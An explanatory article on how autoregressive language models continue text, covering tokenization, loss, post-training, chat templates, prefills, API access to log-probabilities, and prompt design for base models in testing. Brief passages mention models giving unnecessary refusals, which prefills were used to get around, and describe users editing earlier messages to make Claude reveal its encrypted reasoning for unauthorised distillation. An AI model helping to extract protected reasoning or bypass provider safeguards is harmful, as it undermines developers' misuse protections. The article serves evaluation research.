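# Autoregressive language models as text continuers: how continuation-based prompting and testing work

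## How a language model continues a text

An autoregressive language model is a neural network that takes a text and gives a probability to every possible next piece of it. To generate text, the network runs repeatedly, with each chosen piece added to the end of the text before the next run. "Autoregressive" means that the output is fed back in as input. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude work this way, so whatever they produce, whether an answer, a refusal, a sonnet or a command to a search engine, is a continuation of earlier text. A person testing the model writes much of that earlier text.

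### Tokens, probabilities and the loop

Before text reaches the network, a separate program called the tokenizer splits it into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed list, the model's vocabulary. The network therefore receives a row of numbers, never letters. A token is a word or part of a word, often including the space before it. Tokens tend to be larger in English than in other languages because so much of the training text is English. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, gives an example in which 12 German words become 27 tokens, including three for "Trägheit" (inertia) and two for "Ist".

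The input text is called the prefix. For each prefix, the network computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Scores can be any real number, so the softmax function converts them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the prefix "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The scores are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Their exponentials are 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61, which add up to about 7.5. Dividing each by that sum gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. A real vocabulary is far larger, and softmax gives every token in it some probability, however small.

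Ordinary code outside the network then picks a token. It takes the most likely one or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, which settings such as temperature can adjust before the draw. If the code picks "all", it appends the token and runs the network again on "So long and thanks for all", where "the" now has a probability of 0.77 and "your" has 0.17. The loop repeats until the code picks a special token that marks the end of the text or the output reaches a length limit.

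The loop never erases a token it has already produced. If the first draw had been "the", which would happen one time in three, every later token would have had to follow "So long and thanks for the". The loop also treats tokens a person typed and tokens it produced earlier the same way, as part of the prefix.

To get the probability of a longer string, one multiplies. "All the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34, after the original prefix. In general, for a text of tokens x₁ to xₙ,

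p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

where the bar means "given". This is the chain rule of probability, and it is an exact identity, with no approximation in it. The products shrink quickly as texts get longer, so in practice people add logarithms instead: the log-probability of "all the" is about −1.08, and values nearer zero mean likelier text. The chain rule also works on text that the model did not write. A tester can supply any string and read off how probable the model makes it. Kalai and Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), point out that every language model can therefore serve both as a predictor and as a generator of text, although people want different things from the two.

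### Training by prediction

A model learns these probabilities through a guessing task like one that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, gave people around 1950. They guessed a hidden passage letter by letter and were corrected after every miss. In the example that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, about a room with "a small oblong reading lamp on the desk", the player made mistakes mostly at the beginnings of words and guessed the rest with little difficulty. In pretraining, a network guesses each next token in a vast amount of text; Meta used over 15 trillion tokens for its Llama 3.1 405B. After each batch of guesses, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights (the numbers inside it that determine its output) to raise the probability it gives to the true tokens.

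What the algorithm tries to make small is the loss, the average negative log-probability of the true next token:

loss = −(1/n) × [ln p(x₁) + ln p(x₂ | x₁) + … + ln p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

The loss at each position depends only on the probability the network gave the true token. If that probability was 0.2, the loss is the same whether the other 0.8 went to a near-synonym or to nonsense.

For example, the network might give three tokens from Shannon's passage the following probabilities, each based on the true text before that token.

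| True token | Probability | Loss (−ln p) |
|---|---|---|
| lamp | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| on | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.11 |

The joint probability is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09. The losses add up to 2.41, so the mean loss is 0.80 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Two thirds of the loss comes from "on", to which the network assigned a probability of only 0.2. Raising e to the mean loss gives the perplexity, here 2.23, which means that the network's predictions were on average as uncertain as a uniform draw among 2.23 tokens.

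Perplexity depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. If another model's tokenizer split the same three words into six tokens, and that model gave the whole string the same probability of 0.09, its perplexity would be 1.49. That score would look much better, even though the model predicted the text no better. Jurafsky and Martin advise comparing perplexities only between models that share a tokenizer.

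During training, the model predicts each token from the true preceding text, even when its earlier predictions were wrong. When it generates text, its own output becomes part of the prefix, so a wrong date in the second sentence is still there when the model writes the third.

### What the objective teaches, and what it leaves out

A language model learns facts, grammar and manners because each makes some tokens easier to predict, even though the loss has no term for any of them. Jurafsky and Martin give several examples. A scale of size words helps a model finish "The room wasn't just big it was" with "enormous", some arithmetic helps it finish "The square root of 4 is", and a fact about Virginia Woolf helps it finish "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is". A model can learn bias in the same way. In another of their examples, a model trained on enough sentences that begin "The professor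 said that" and continue with "he" will learn to associate professors with men.

A model also learns formats from its training text. The web has many question-and-answer pages, so after "Q: Who wrote 'The Origin of Species'? A:" a good model gives "Charles" a high probability, and then "Darwin" after "Charles". The model learns style in the same way. Texts such as contracts and teenagers' posts usually keep the same style throughout, so a model that predicted a change of register halfway through would have a higher loss.

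A language model can also use the reliability of the preceding text to predict what comes next. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) uses a toy dataset of short sequences, each containing two statements. A small share of the statements are false, and true statements tend to appear together. A model can therefore predict the second statement better if it first works out whether the first is true. If real text behaves similarly, and people who get one thing wrong often get the next thing wrong too, then a prefix full of errors is likely to be followed by more errors.

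The training objective rewards predicting the likely text even when that text is false. The classic demonstration is *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The best model tested, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, answered 58% of them truthfully, against 94% for a human. Larger models generally did worse. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, which is true but unhelpful. The largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck, which is false but a very good prediction of what people write about broken mirrors. The 58% should be read with caution, because Lin and colleagues discarded many questions that GPT-3 got right and kept ones it got wrong, and models have changed enormously since. But the mechanism, which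 the paper calls the "imitative falsehood", comes from the training objective and is not specific to any one model.

True statements might have an advantage over equally common false ones because errors vary more. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only matched those frequencies would put 50% of its probability on the correct version. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters put 59% there, and smaller ones showed no preference for the truth. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the preference vanished at every size in the main experiment, though models slightly preferred the truth to a different false rule in another experiment. The models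 were tiny and the texts artificial, but the result suggests that learning to predict text filters out random errors a little and consistent falsehoods hardly at all.

Even a model trained on perfectly accurate text would still make errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a well-trained base model must make errors at roughly twice the rate it does on the easier task of telling valid statements from invalid ones. For example, there is no pattern for working out a stranger's birthday, and 364 wrong dates look just as plausible as the right one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong.

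Kalai and colleagues also object to blaming these errors on "autocomplete", because people produce one word at a time too and their proof doesn't rely on next-word prediction. They argue that the errors come from fitting any model to the distribution of text. I think they are right, or at least that the token-by-token loop explains how to steer a model much better than why the model is wrong.

### From base models to assistants

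A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, showed how much such a model could do. When a user typed a question and added something like "the answer is", the most likely continuation was often the answer. GPT-3 followed in June 2020 with 175 billion parameters, and the publisher O'Reilly describes it as a "completion engine" with many abilities still latent. In 2022 OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to follow instructions and then released ChatGPT, and in 2024 its o1 model began to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. OpenAI's later models include GPT-6.2 Astra, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as the company's model for the hardest projects. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* ranked it behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and ahead of Google's Gemini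 4 Carbon. OpenAI still charges by the token, at $8 per million for input and $40 per million for output.

GPT-3 differs from these assistants in that it lacks their post-training. In *Postraining I*, a lecture note from Columbia University, Hewitt explains the need for post-training with the question "What year was Columbia University founded?" A base model may well have the answer, 1754, in its weights. But on the web such a question often appears in a list of questions, so a likely continuation is "What year was Princeton University founded?" Similarly, when an early GPT model was given the instruction to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it continued with an instruction to explain gravity to a six-year-old. Post-training addresses this problem by changing the model, but a tester can also get around it by rewriting the prefix, for instance by putting a solved example first.

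Post-training usually has three stages. In instruction tuning, developers train the base model on instructions paired with good responses. The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that it counts only the response tokens, so the model learns to predict answers and not the users' questions. In preference alignment, developers take two responses to the same prompt and raise the probability of the better one and lower that of the worse one. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems that a program can check, such as maths, and training raises the probability of the kind of output that led to correct answers. Instruction tuning works fast. In an exercise in the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter, a base model with a billion parameters rambles and repeats the prompt at first, but after a few hundred training steps it gives concise answers and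 stops.

All three stages change the model's weights, and therefore the probabilities it assigns to tokens. The generation loop stays the same. The model takes the text so far and computes a probability for each possible next token, a decoding procedure picks one and appends it, and the model runs again on the longer text.

Reinforcement learning changes a base model's next-token probabilities little at most positions. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), from the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, took solutions to competition maths problems written by reinforcement-trained models and compared the trained and base models' distributions at every token, given the same prefix. With one training method the two were nearly identical at more than 83% of positions, and with a more conservative method at more than 98%. Where they differed, training had mostly reshuffled tokens to which the base model already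 gave high probability. Instruction tuning changed the probabilities at more positions, and *The Imitation Game* (2026) likewise finds broader shifts from it, many in formatting words. The gap between base and instruction-tuned models also narrows as a reply gets longer, according to *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025), because the text so far already shows what kind of text it is.

Post-training can have a large effect on a model's answers even when it changes few of the model's token choices. In a solution of 1,000 tokens, 98% agreement leaves up to 20 tokens where the models differ, and one different token early on can change everything after it. The Qwen team tested this by letting the base model write but replacing a small fraction of its tokens with the trained model's choices. The base model's accuracy rose towards the trained model's. When the team instead put a few of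 the base model's tokens into the trained model's solutions, accuracy fell to the base level. These tests covered only maths and mostly one family of models. Commercial assistants go through much more training than these models did, and nobody outside the companies can run the same comparison on them.

Post-training also changes what a probability means. When a base model gives a token a probability of 0.3, it is estimating how often that token follows similar text. After post-training has rewarded some outputs and penalised others, the probability is only how often the model will produce that token. Kalai and Vempala observe that post-training tends to reduce false statements but make the probabilities less well calibrated, so testers may be misled if they read a post-trained model's probabilities as degrees of confidence.

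### A conversation written out as one text

The network receives a chat as a single string, although the chat window shows separate messages. Software builds that string with a chat template, a fixed set of markers that show where each message begins and ends and who it is from. The markers are tokens like any others, with their own numbers in the vocabulary, and the examples used in post-training are full of them.

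OpenAI (2025) published the template for gpt-oss, a family of models whose weights anyone can download, with a short example. A user asks "What is 2 + 2?", gets an answer, and then asks "What about 9 / 2?" At the second question, the network receives the whole conversation as one string, normally preceded by general instructions. The first question appears as a marker that opens a message, the word "user", a marker that opens the content, the text "What is 2 + 2?" and a marker that closes the message. The answer follows as another opening marker, the word "assistant", a label for text that the user may see, the text "2 + 2 = 4." and the closing marker. The second question has the same format as the first. The string ends with one more opening marker and the word "assistant", which start a message that has no content yet.

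A document like that most likely continues with the assistant's message, so the model writes that message. It begins with a label for private reasoning, followed by the reasoning itself. It then closes that message, opens another with the label for visible text, and gives the answer. Finally, it also predicts the token that means the reply is complete, and the software stops the loop when that token appears.

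All the information the model has about a chat is in the string. Its weights do not change during the chat, and its second answer can take account of the first only because the software has copied the first into the new prefix. OpenAI tells developers to drop the reasoning from earlier finished replies and to replace the token that ended each reply with the ordinary closing marker, so at the second question the model continues a slightly edited record of what it wrote at the first. An agent, a model that can call other programs, works the same way. The software adds the result of a search or a calculation as another message, and the model continues from there.

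Other developers use different markers, and a model can perform poorly with the wrong ones. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss will not work correctly outside its own format. A base model needs only the beginning of a text, without a template. An assistant's reply starts where the string ends, so a tester who controls the string can also write the first few words of the reply, called a prefill, for the model to continue.

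## Choosing a model and a form of access

Testers who download a model's weights and run it themselves can write the whole string. But a tester who sends requests to a company's servers through an API (a programming interface) can write only the parts the company accepts, and sees only the output the company returns.

Testers commonly access a model in one of four ways. They can download the weights and run the tokenizer, network and decoding code on their own or rented machines. They can use a hosted raw-text completion service, which takes one string and returns its continuation without adding a chat template. The other two ways are through chat APIs, which take a list of messages and put them into the template themselves. Some chat APIs accept a prefill, which is the start of a reply sent as an unfinished last message, while in others the model always begins the reply.

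| | Downloaded weights | Raw-text completion | Chat API with prefill | Chat API without prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact control of the prefix | Yes | Nearly, if the provider adds nothing | Message contents and the start of the reply | Message contents only |
| Log-probabilities of output | Yes | Often, for the likeliest tokens | Depends on the provider | Some models, often only with reasoning off |
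| Log-probabilities of supplied text | Yes | Depends on the provider | Rarely | Rarely |
| Edits to earlier turns | Yes | Yes, as part of the string | Usually | Usually, but the model may lose its earlier reasoning |
| Visible reasoning | Yes | Yes, if the model writes any | Depends on the provider | Often encrypted |
| Repeatable results | Yes, with the same software and hardware | No guarantee | No guarantee | No guarantee |

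The form of access also limits the choice of model. Developers offer the strongest models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, only as a service, and models that anyone can download are somewhat weaker. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 models in April 2026, it estimated that the larger one was three to six months behind the best closed models (quoted in Willison, 2026, *DeepSeek V4*).

### Base models that anyone can download

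A tester who wants a base model now has to choose mainly from downloadable models. DeepSeek offers V4-Flash-Base, which has 284 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them for each token. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), also evaluates the larger V4-Pro-Base. On LongBench-V2, a test with questions about long texts, Pro-Base scored 51.5 and Flash-Base 44.7, compared with 40.2 for the previous generation's base model. Each prompt included one solved example.

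Arcee AI has published three checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from a single training run. Trinity-Large-TrueBase is the model after 10 trillion tokens, before any instruction data. Trinity-Large-Base is the model at the end of pretraining, after 17 trillion tokens. Trinity-Large-Preview is a lightly post-trained chat model.

Arcee AI published TrueBase because the word "base" has become unreliable. According to Arcee AI, most releases called "base" include instruction data or early alignment work, or come after annealing, the late phase of training when the weights change in ever smaller steps. If such a model answers a question neatly, the tester can't tell whether it learned to do so from ordinary web pages or from examples written for assistants. TrueBase removes that doubt, but comparing it with Trinity-Large-Base doesn't isolate the effect of instruction data, because that later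 checkpoint was also trained on 7 trillion more tokens, annealed, and trained on longer texts. TrueBase handles only 8,192 tokens at a time, so it is unsuitable for tests that use long documents.

These models are free to download but expensive to run. At 16 bits per parameter, TrueBase's 398 billion parameters take up about 796 GB, far more than an ordinary computer's memory. The case for publishing weights anyway is partly commercial. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* that organisations need models they can audit, host and adapt on systems they own, which is much the same as what an outside tester needs.

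### Hosted models in late 2026

OpenAI's API used to be the easiest place to find a base model. In January 2024 OpenAI retired the original GPT-3 models, offering two newer base models, davinci-002 and babbage-002, in their place. In September 2025 it scheduled both to shut down on 28 September 2026, along with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model that followed instructions but still took raw text. OpenAI no longer lists any of the three among its upcoming shutdowns. The replacements it recommended, gpt-5-mini and gpt-4.1-mini, are chat models.

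DeepSeek still accepts raw text through its *FIM Completion API (Beta)*, which uses V4-Pro or a Flash model to continue a string or fill a gap between two strings. These appear to be the post-trained models, so the tester gets an assistant without its chat template rather than a base model. The API can return log-probabilities for each token it generates and for up to 20 of the most likely candidates. It can also repeat the prompt in its output, but not in the same request as log-probabilities, so it can't directly score text the tester supplies.

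A tester can partly get around this by requesting one token at a time and looking for the next token of the supplied text among the 20 candidates. A passage of 100 tokens then takes 100 requests. If a token is missing from the list, the tester knows only that its probability is no higher than the twentieth candidate's, and so at most 1 in 21. With downloaded weights, the tester can score the whole passage in one run of the network.

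Several chat APIs still let the tester begin the reply. Alibaba Cloud's *Partial mode* continues any assistant message that the developer marks as partial. In one example, a user asks for a photo caption, the developer starts the reply with "Today I discovered a hidden-gem café", and the model continues by praising the tiramisu. The feature works with Alibaba's Qwen4-Max and some models from other companies, including Kimi K3.1 Pro, but many other Qwen models support it only with reasoning switched off. DeepSeek's *Chat Prefix Completion (Beta)* describes a similar feature. Its sample code uses the model deepseek-chat, so testers should confirm with a trial request that the feature works with V4.

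According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, Claude 4.6 models, Claude Mythos Preview and all later models no longer accept prefills and return an error if the request ends with an unfinished assistant message. Older models still accept prefills, and developers can still put assistant messages elsewhere in the conversation. To resume an interrupted reply, Anthropic suggests quoting its last words in a user message and asking Claude to continue. This works for ordinary use but changes the test, because the model receives the text as a user's quotation instead of a reply the assistant has already begun.

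### Limits on editing the model's reasoning

Anthropic has also restricted edits to earlier parts of a conversation. The API returns Claude's reasoning as an encrypted "thinking block", which developers send back with the next request so that the model can build on it. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* notice, the API now checks whether the system prompt (the general instructions at the start), the tools and the earlier messages are the same as when the model produced the block. If they differ, the request fails unless the developer has chosen to drop the affected blocks, in which case Claude continues the edited conversation without that reasoning.

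The rule applies to every API account for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. For Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. A tester with an older account can therefore run experiments on Opus 5.5 that someone with a newer account can't repeat.

Anthropic's reason is to prevent distillation, which here means training another model on Claude's output without permission. Encryption alone did not prevent this, because a user could alter earlier messages to get Claude to write out its hidden reasoning in readable form. Anthropic describes industrial-scale operations with thousands of fake accounts, and warns that a model trained on the results can gain Claude's abilities without its safeguards against misuse such as cyberattacks and weapons development. It also acknowledges that developers edit conversations for legitimate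 reasons.

Transcripts that include reasoning are also harder to share. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* documentation, an account can use thinking blocks from Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 only if that account, or one linked to it, produced them. If a laboratory submits a transcript from another laboratory's unlinked account, the API drops the thinking blocks without returning an error, and Claude continues from the visible text alone. The second laboratory might then get a different result and attribute the difference to chance. It can detect this by checking the response's "input_transformations" field, where the API lists the blocks it dropped.

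OpenAI also encrypts reasoning. *Using GPT-6*, in its part on the older GPT-5.6, says that developers who manage their own conversation history without storing it at OpenAI must send encrypted reasoning items back. With downloaded weights, the reasoning is ordinary text that a tester can read and rewrite.

### Which closed models return log-probabilities

Whether an OpenAI model returns log-probabilities depends on whether the developer can switch its reasoning off. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities, along with the temperature setting, unless the reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can be set to "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol cannot, so those two return no log-probabilities. The guide does not cover the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

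Support for log-probabilities can also disappear without explanation. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer reported that requests for log-probabilities from GPT-5.2 had worked until a few days earlier but now produced a server error. Another user tried different settings and found that the model still returned the log-probability of the chosen token and one candidate, but requests for two or more candidates failed. Users could not tell from the error message whether this was a bug or a deliberate change.

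Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) presented them as a way to see why the model chose one word over another. A user in the thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* later reported that they had stopped working overnight on two preview models, and that a message said the models did not support them. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, another forum user, J_Kvt, reported getting none from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them. These are individual reports from before Gemini 4, so anyone planning a test should send a trial request to the current model.

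### What testers lose, and the case for narrower access

Without log-probabilities, a tester has to estimate a continuation's probability by counting how often it appears in samples. Suppose a model gives a harmful continuation a probability of 1 in 100,000, or a log-probability of about −11.5. If the model's provider returns log-probabilities for supplied text, the tester can get that number in one request. Otherwise, a tester who drew 1,000 samples would have a 99% chance of never seeing the continuation. A company that serves millions of conversations a day would see it regularly.

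Without prefills, testers can't directly check what a model does once a reply has started badly. The limits on editing also make it harder to find out which earlier message caused a decision. Developers still have the weights and can run all these tests, so outsiders increasingly have to trust the developers' results.

Once a provider retires a model, tests run on it can't be repeated. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, and the two models it recommended in place of davinci-002 are due to shut down on 11 December 2026 and 14 January 2027. Tests on a downloaded checkpoint can be repeated as long as someone keeps the files.

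Developers have reasons for these changes that have little to do with testers. OpenAI cited declining usage, reliability and a simpler choice for customers as reasons for retiring its old models. Anthropic says it ended prefills because newer models follow instructions well enough to make most of them unnecessary. It notes that people used prefills to get around unnecessary refusals, but it doesn't cite misuse as a reason for removing them. As for preserved thinking, a thinking block can contain private information, and keeping conversations unchanged lets the API reuse earlier computation, which makes requests cheaper and faster.

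The distillation argument is the most serious of these, because Anthropic describes a specific way to extract reasoning that the rule makes harder. But Anthropic gives no figures for how much reasoning people extracted this way, and the rule equally affects a safety researcher editing a transcript and someone distilling the model. A developer could lift the restrictions only for testers it has vetted, but it would then be choosing who gets to examine its models.

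### Faults that access can hide

A provider may add a system prompt that the tester never sees. The tester might then conclude that training made a model cautious when the cause was a hidden instruction. The tester can check for this by comparing the provider's count of input tokens with their own. If a question is 12 tokens long and the provider reports 20, the chat template probably accounts for the other eight. If the provider reports 900, the input contains more than the question and the template. In one of Alibaba Cloud's sample responses, the count is 48 tokens for a one-line instruction and four lines of code, too few for the input to include a long hidden prompt. This check fails if the provider leaves its own text out of the count. For a model with public weights, the tester can also run the same questions on a downloaded copy and compare the answers.

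A wrong chat template is harder to notice because the model usually still answers, but less well. Even the right template can produce different strings from the same messages, depending on its arguments. NVIDIA's sample code for its hosted copy of DeepSeek V4 Flash uses template arguments to turn reasoning on and set its effort, then looks for the reasoning text under two names. A tester who left out the arguments or checked only one name might conclude that the model doesn't reason. With downloaded weights, a tester can check the template by printing the finished string and comparing it, marker by marker, with the developer's published example.

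If the tester cannot see the string, they can run a public benchmark and compare the score with the developer's. This comparison also reveals mistakes in setting up a base model. Arcee AI reports that TrueBase solves 80.4% of the school maths problems in GSM8K after eight solved examples, with a standard error of 1.1 points. A tester who gets 60% under the same conditions has almost certainly made a mistake in the setup.

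The weights may also be compressed, usually by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. This saves memory but can change the model's probabilities. Dividing the size of the files by the number of parameters gives the average storage per weight. Willison gives the size of the post-trained V4 Flash as 160 GB, or about 4.5 bits for each of its 284 billion parameters, and hoped that a further compressed copy would fit on a laptop with 128 GB of memory. DeepSeek lists V4-Flash-Base in a mostly 8-bit format, so differences between the two models may come from precision as well as training. If a model is hosted and its files are unavailable, a tester can give it and a reference copy the same prefixes and compare their log-probabilities. If the host doesn't return log-probabilities, the tester can compare many samples from each copy.

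Finally, a provider can change the model behind a name. Alibaba Cloud's *qwen-plus* page describes that name as equivalent to a version dated 1 December 2025, but the name would stay the same if the company switched it to a later version. Testers should request the dated version if one exists and record it with their results. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* describes a "system fingerprint", a code in each response that helps developers notice changes to the system behind the API. OpenAI does not guarantee identical results even for requests with the same settings and random seed.

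The most dependable way to check for changes during a study is to repeat a fixed set of prompts at the start and end. Suppose a model answers "yes" to one prompt in 70 of 100 samples on Monday and 50 of 100 on Friday. The standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, so a drop of 20 is nearly three standard errors and probably means something changed. A drop from 70 to 64 could easily be chance. Log-probabilities would reveal a shift of that size in a handful of requests.

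## Writing the text to be continued

After choosing a model, the tester writes the prefix. For a base model, this is the beginning of a document in which the desired text would naturally come next.

The tester decides what kind of document would contain the wanted text, writes that document up to the point where the text would begin, adds solved examples if the task is still unclear, and sets where the output stops. For a French translation, the document might be a phrase book, with an English sentence followed by "French:". For a program, it might be a source file that ends just after a comment describing the next function.

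The last few characters of a prefix strongly affect how the model continues it. QSTN's *Using Base Models*, a tutorial for survey software, gives Qwen3-0.6B-Base a question about how to spend a quiet afternoon, with four lettered options. When the prefix ended after the options, the model added a sentence about each option being "answered by a percentage". When it ended with "Answer: (", the model produced "A", the letter for reading a book. The open bracket makes a letter the likely next token, and the software stops the output at the closing bracket. The test used one question and a very small model, and "A" was also the first option, so the result shows that the ending controls the format but not that the model favours that option.

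A base model needs a stopping rule because most documents continue after the answer. The rule can use a stop string, such as a line break for one-line answers or "Q:" for a page of questions. The stop string must not occur inside a good answer. For example, ending the output at every full stop would cut "St. Petersburg" to "St". A length limit ends outputs in which the stop string never appears.

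### One question with three prefixes

Hewitt's question about the founding of Columbia University shows how the document changes the answer. The wrong continuations in the table are typical, and a real model would produce each only some of the time.

| Prefix | Typical wrong continuation | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| "What year was Columbia University founded?" | "What year was Princeton University founded?" | Write a document in which an answer comes next |
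| A page headed "Columbia University: frequently asked questions", with the question after "Q:" and then "A:" on a new line | A paragraph of college history, then another question | Stop at the next "Q:" and show that answers are short |
| "What year was Harvard founded? 1636." and then the Columbia question on a new line | A wrong year, or the right year and then a question about Yale | Stop at the line break and check the year |

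The bare question could also open a forum post, so Hewitt lists "I've wondered about this for a long time" as another likely continuation. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) describes four common failures of base models given a plain request: repeating the question, inventing more questions, adding background, and answering incoherently or unhelpfully.

The question-and-answer page makes an answer likely but doesn't determine its length. The Harvard example makes a one-year answer likely, because a line with a question and a year will probably be followed by another like it. A model given this example may still produce the wrong year, which is the error the tester wants to measure.

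Even then, the tester should check all four digits of the year. Depending on the tokenizer, the first token of the answer could be "1", "17" or "175". A high probability for "17" doesn't show that the model has learned the date, because "17" also begins 1746, the year of Princeton's founding.

### What the examples tell the model

Few-shot prompting means putting solved examples in the prefix. Without changing the model's weights, the examples provide evidence about what kind of document this is and make continuations that break the pattern less likely.

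An early example is OpenAI's GPT-3 on LAMBADA, a test in which a model reads a passage and predicts its last word. Nothing in the passage shows that it ends after one more word, so a language model also assigns probability to words that would continue the sentence. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) addressed this by rewriting the passages as fill-in-the-blank exercises. One example reads "Alice was friends with Bob. Alice went to visit her friend", followed by a blank, an arrow and the answer "Bob". GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no examples, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several. The previous best result was 68.0%.

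The gain from 76.2% to 86.4% combines the effects of the examples and the blanks, because the test without examples used ordinary passages and only the others had blanks. Accuracy dropped with one example, which suggests that the blank didn't help until the model had enough examples to recognise the pattern. The smallest model lost almost 20% with the examples, so a prefix that helps one model can reduce another's accuracy.

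GPT-3 may also have memorised some of the test passages. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) reports OpenAI's estimate that 57% of the LAMBADA test examples appeared in GPT-3's training data. OpenAI's analysis found that this had a negligible effect on the score, and memorisation wouldn't easily explain why changing the format made a ten-point difference. The difference between the scores is therefore easier to trust than the scores themselves.

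Examples help most when the format is unfamiliar. With several examples instead of none, GPT-3's accuracy rose from 64.3% to 71.2% on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, and from 14.4% to 41.5% on WebQuestions. Its weights stayed the same and the examples were unrelated questions, so it can't have learned the missing facts from them. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* suggests that the style of the WebQuestions questions or answers was unlike the training text. Testing only without examples would have badly underestimated what GPT-3 could answer.

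Lin and colleagues tested how far examples can turn a base model into an assistant. Their method, URIAL, puts about 1,000 tokens of text before the user's question, consisting of a general description of a helpful assistant and three solved examples. The sample answers imitate ChatGPT's style, with a friendly opening, a numbered list and a short summary. In one example, the question is about torturing a friend who stole money, and the answer explains what is wrong with the idea and offers better ones.

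GPT-4 and ChatGPT then graded the replies to 1,000 instructions from 1 to 5. The base version of Llama 2 7B averaged 2.90 with a simple template, 3.18 with plainly written examples and 4.33 with URIAL, compared with 4.47 for Meta's chat version. Mistral 7B scored 4.63 with URIAL, higher than its official instruction-tuned version at 4.44. The grades may partly reflect a preference for the ChatGPT style that URIAL's examples were written to imitate, although human comparisons agreed with the automatic ones 87.8% of the time. The models are also old and small, and Lin and colleagues say that coding, maths and agent tasks may still need training. Even so, the results show that a base model's poor replies to a bare request are weak evidence about what it knows.

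### The author a prefix implies

A prefix also carries evidence about who wrote it. The people who wrote the documents in a training corpus disagree with one another, but each document is mostly consistent, so a model predicts better if it can infer what sort of author wrote the text so far.

Andreas (2022) tested this in *Language Models as Agent Models* on an artificial encyclopedia of 10,000 articles. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed a different set, and a third believed both, including the contradictions. A small network trained on the articles, without author labels, generated the three kinds of article in nearly equal shares. A simple classifier could identify the kind of author 98% of the time from the network's internal state at the fifth token.

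In the idealised case, the probability of the next piece of text is an average over possible authors:

p(next | prefix) = Σ p(author | prefix) × p(next | author, prefix)

Suppose that half of all quiz pages come from careful authors, who get 95% of answers right, and half from careless ones, who get 60% right. With no examples, the next answer is right with probability 0.775. After two correct examples, the chance that the author is careful rises to 71%, and the next answer is right with probability 0.85. After two wrong examples, the chance that the author is careful falls below 2%, and the next answer is right with probability of about 0.60. This calculation shows why wrong examples can do harm even when their format is perfect, although a real model doesn't work through a list of authors this way. Hewitt's lecture note gives Harvard's founding year as 1640 instead of 1636. The example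 would still lead a model to answer with a year, but a tester should correct it.

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) proposes that real models group authors in this way, into more and less truthful types. Direct evidence that errors in a text lead models to write more errors comes from code. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025), seven models completed code at places prone to bugs. They produced on average 151 correct completions and 149 buggy ones, and 44% of the bugs were identical to ones programmers had made there before. The models may have been imitating careless authors, but they may also have remembered the old code, or such places may be hard to get right.

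A character's beliefs can also differ from the narrator's. Andreas gave a version of GPT-3 a story in which Pat watches a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum chamber. When the prefix called Pat a physicist, the model had Pat predict that they would fall at the same rate. When the prefix said Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model had Pat predict that the ball would land first, and the narration then corrected the mistake. A tester who graded only Pat's prediction would have concluded that the model could not give the correct answer.

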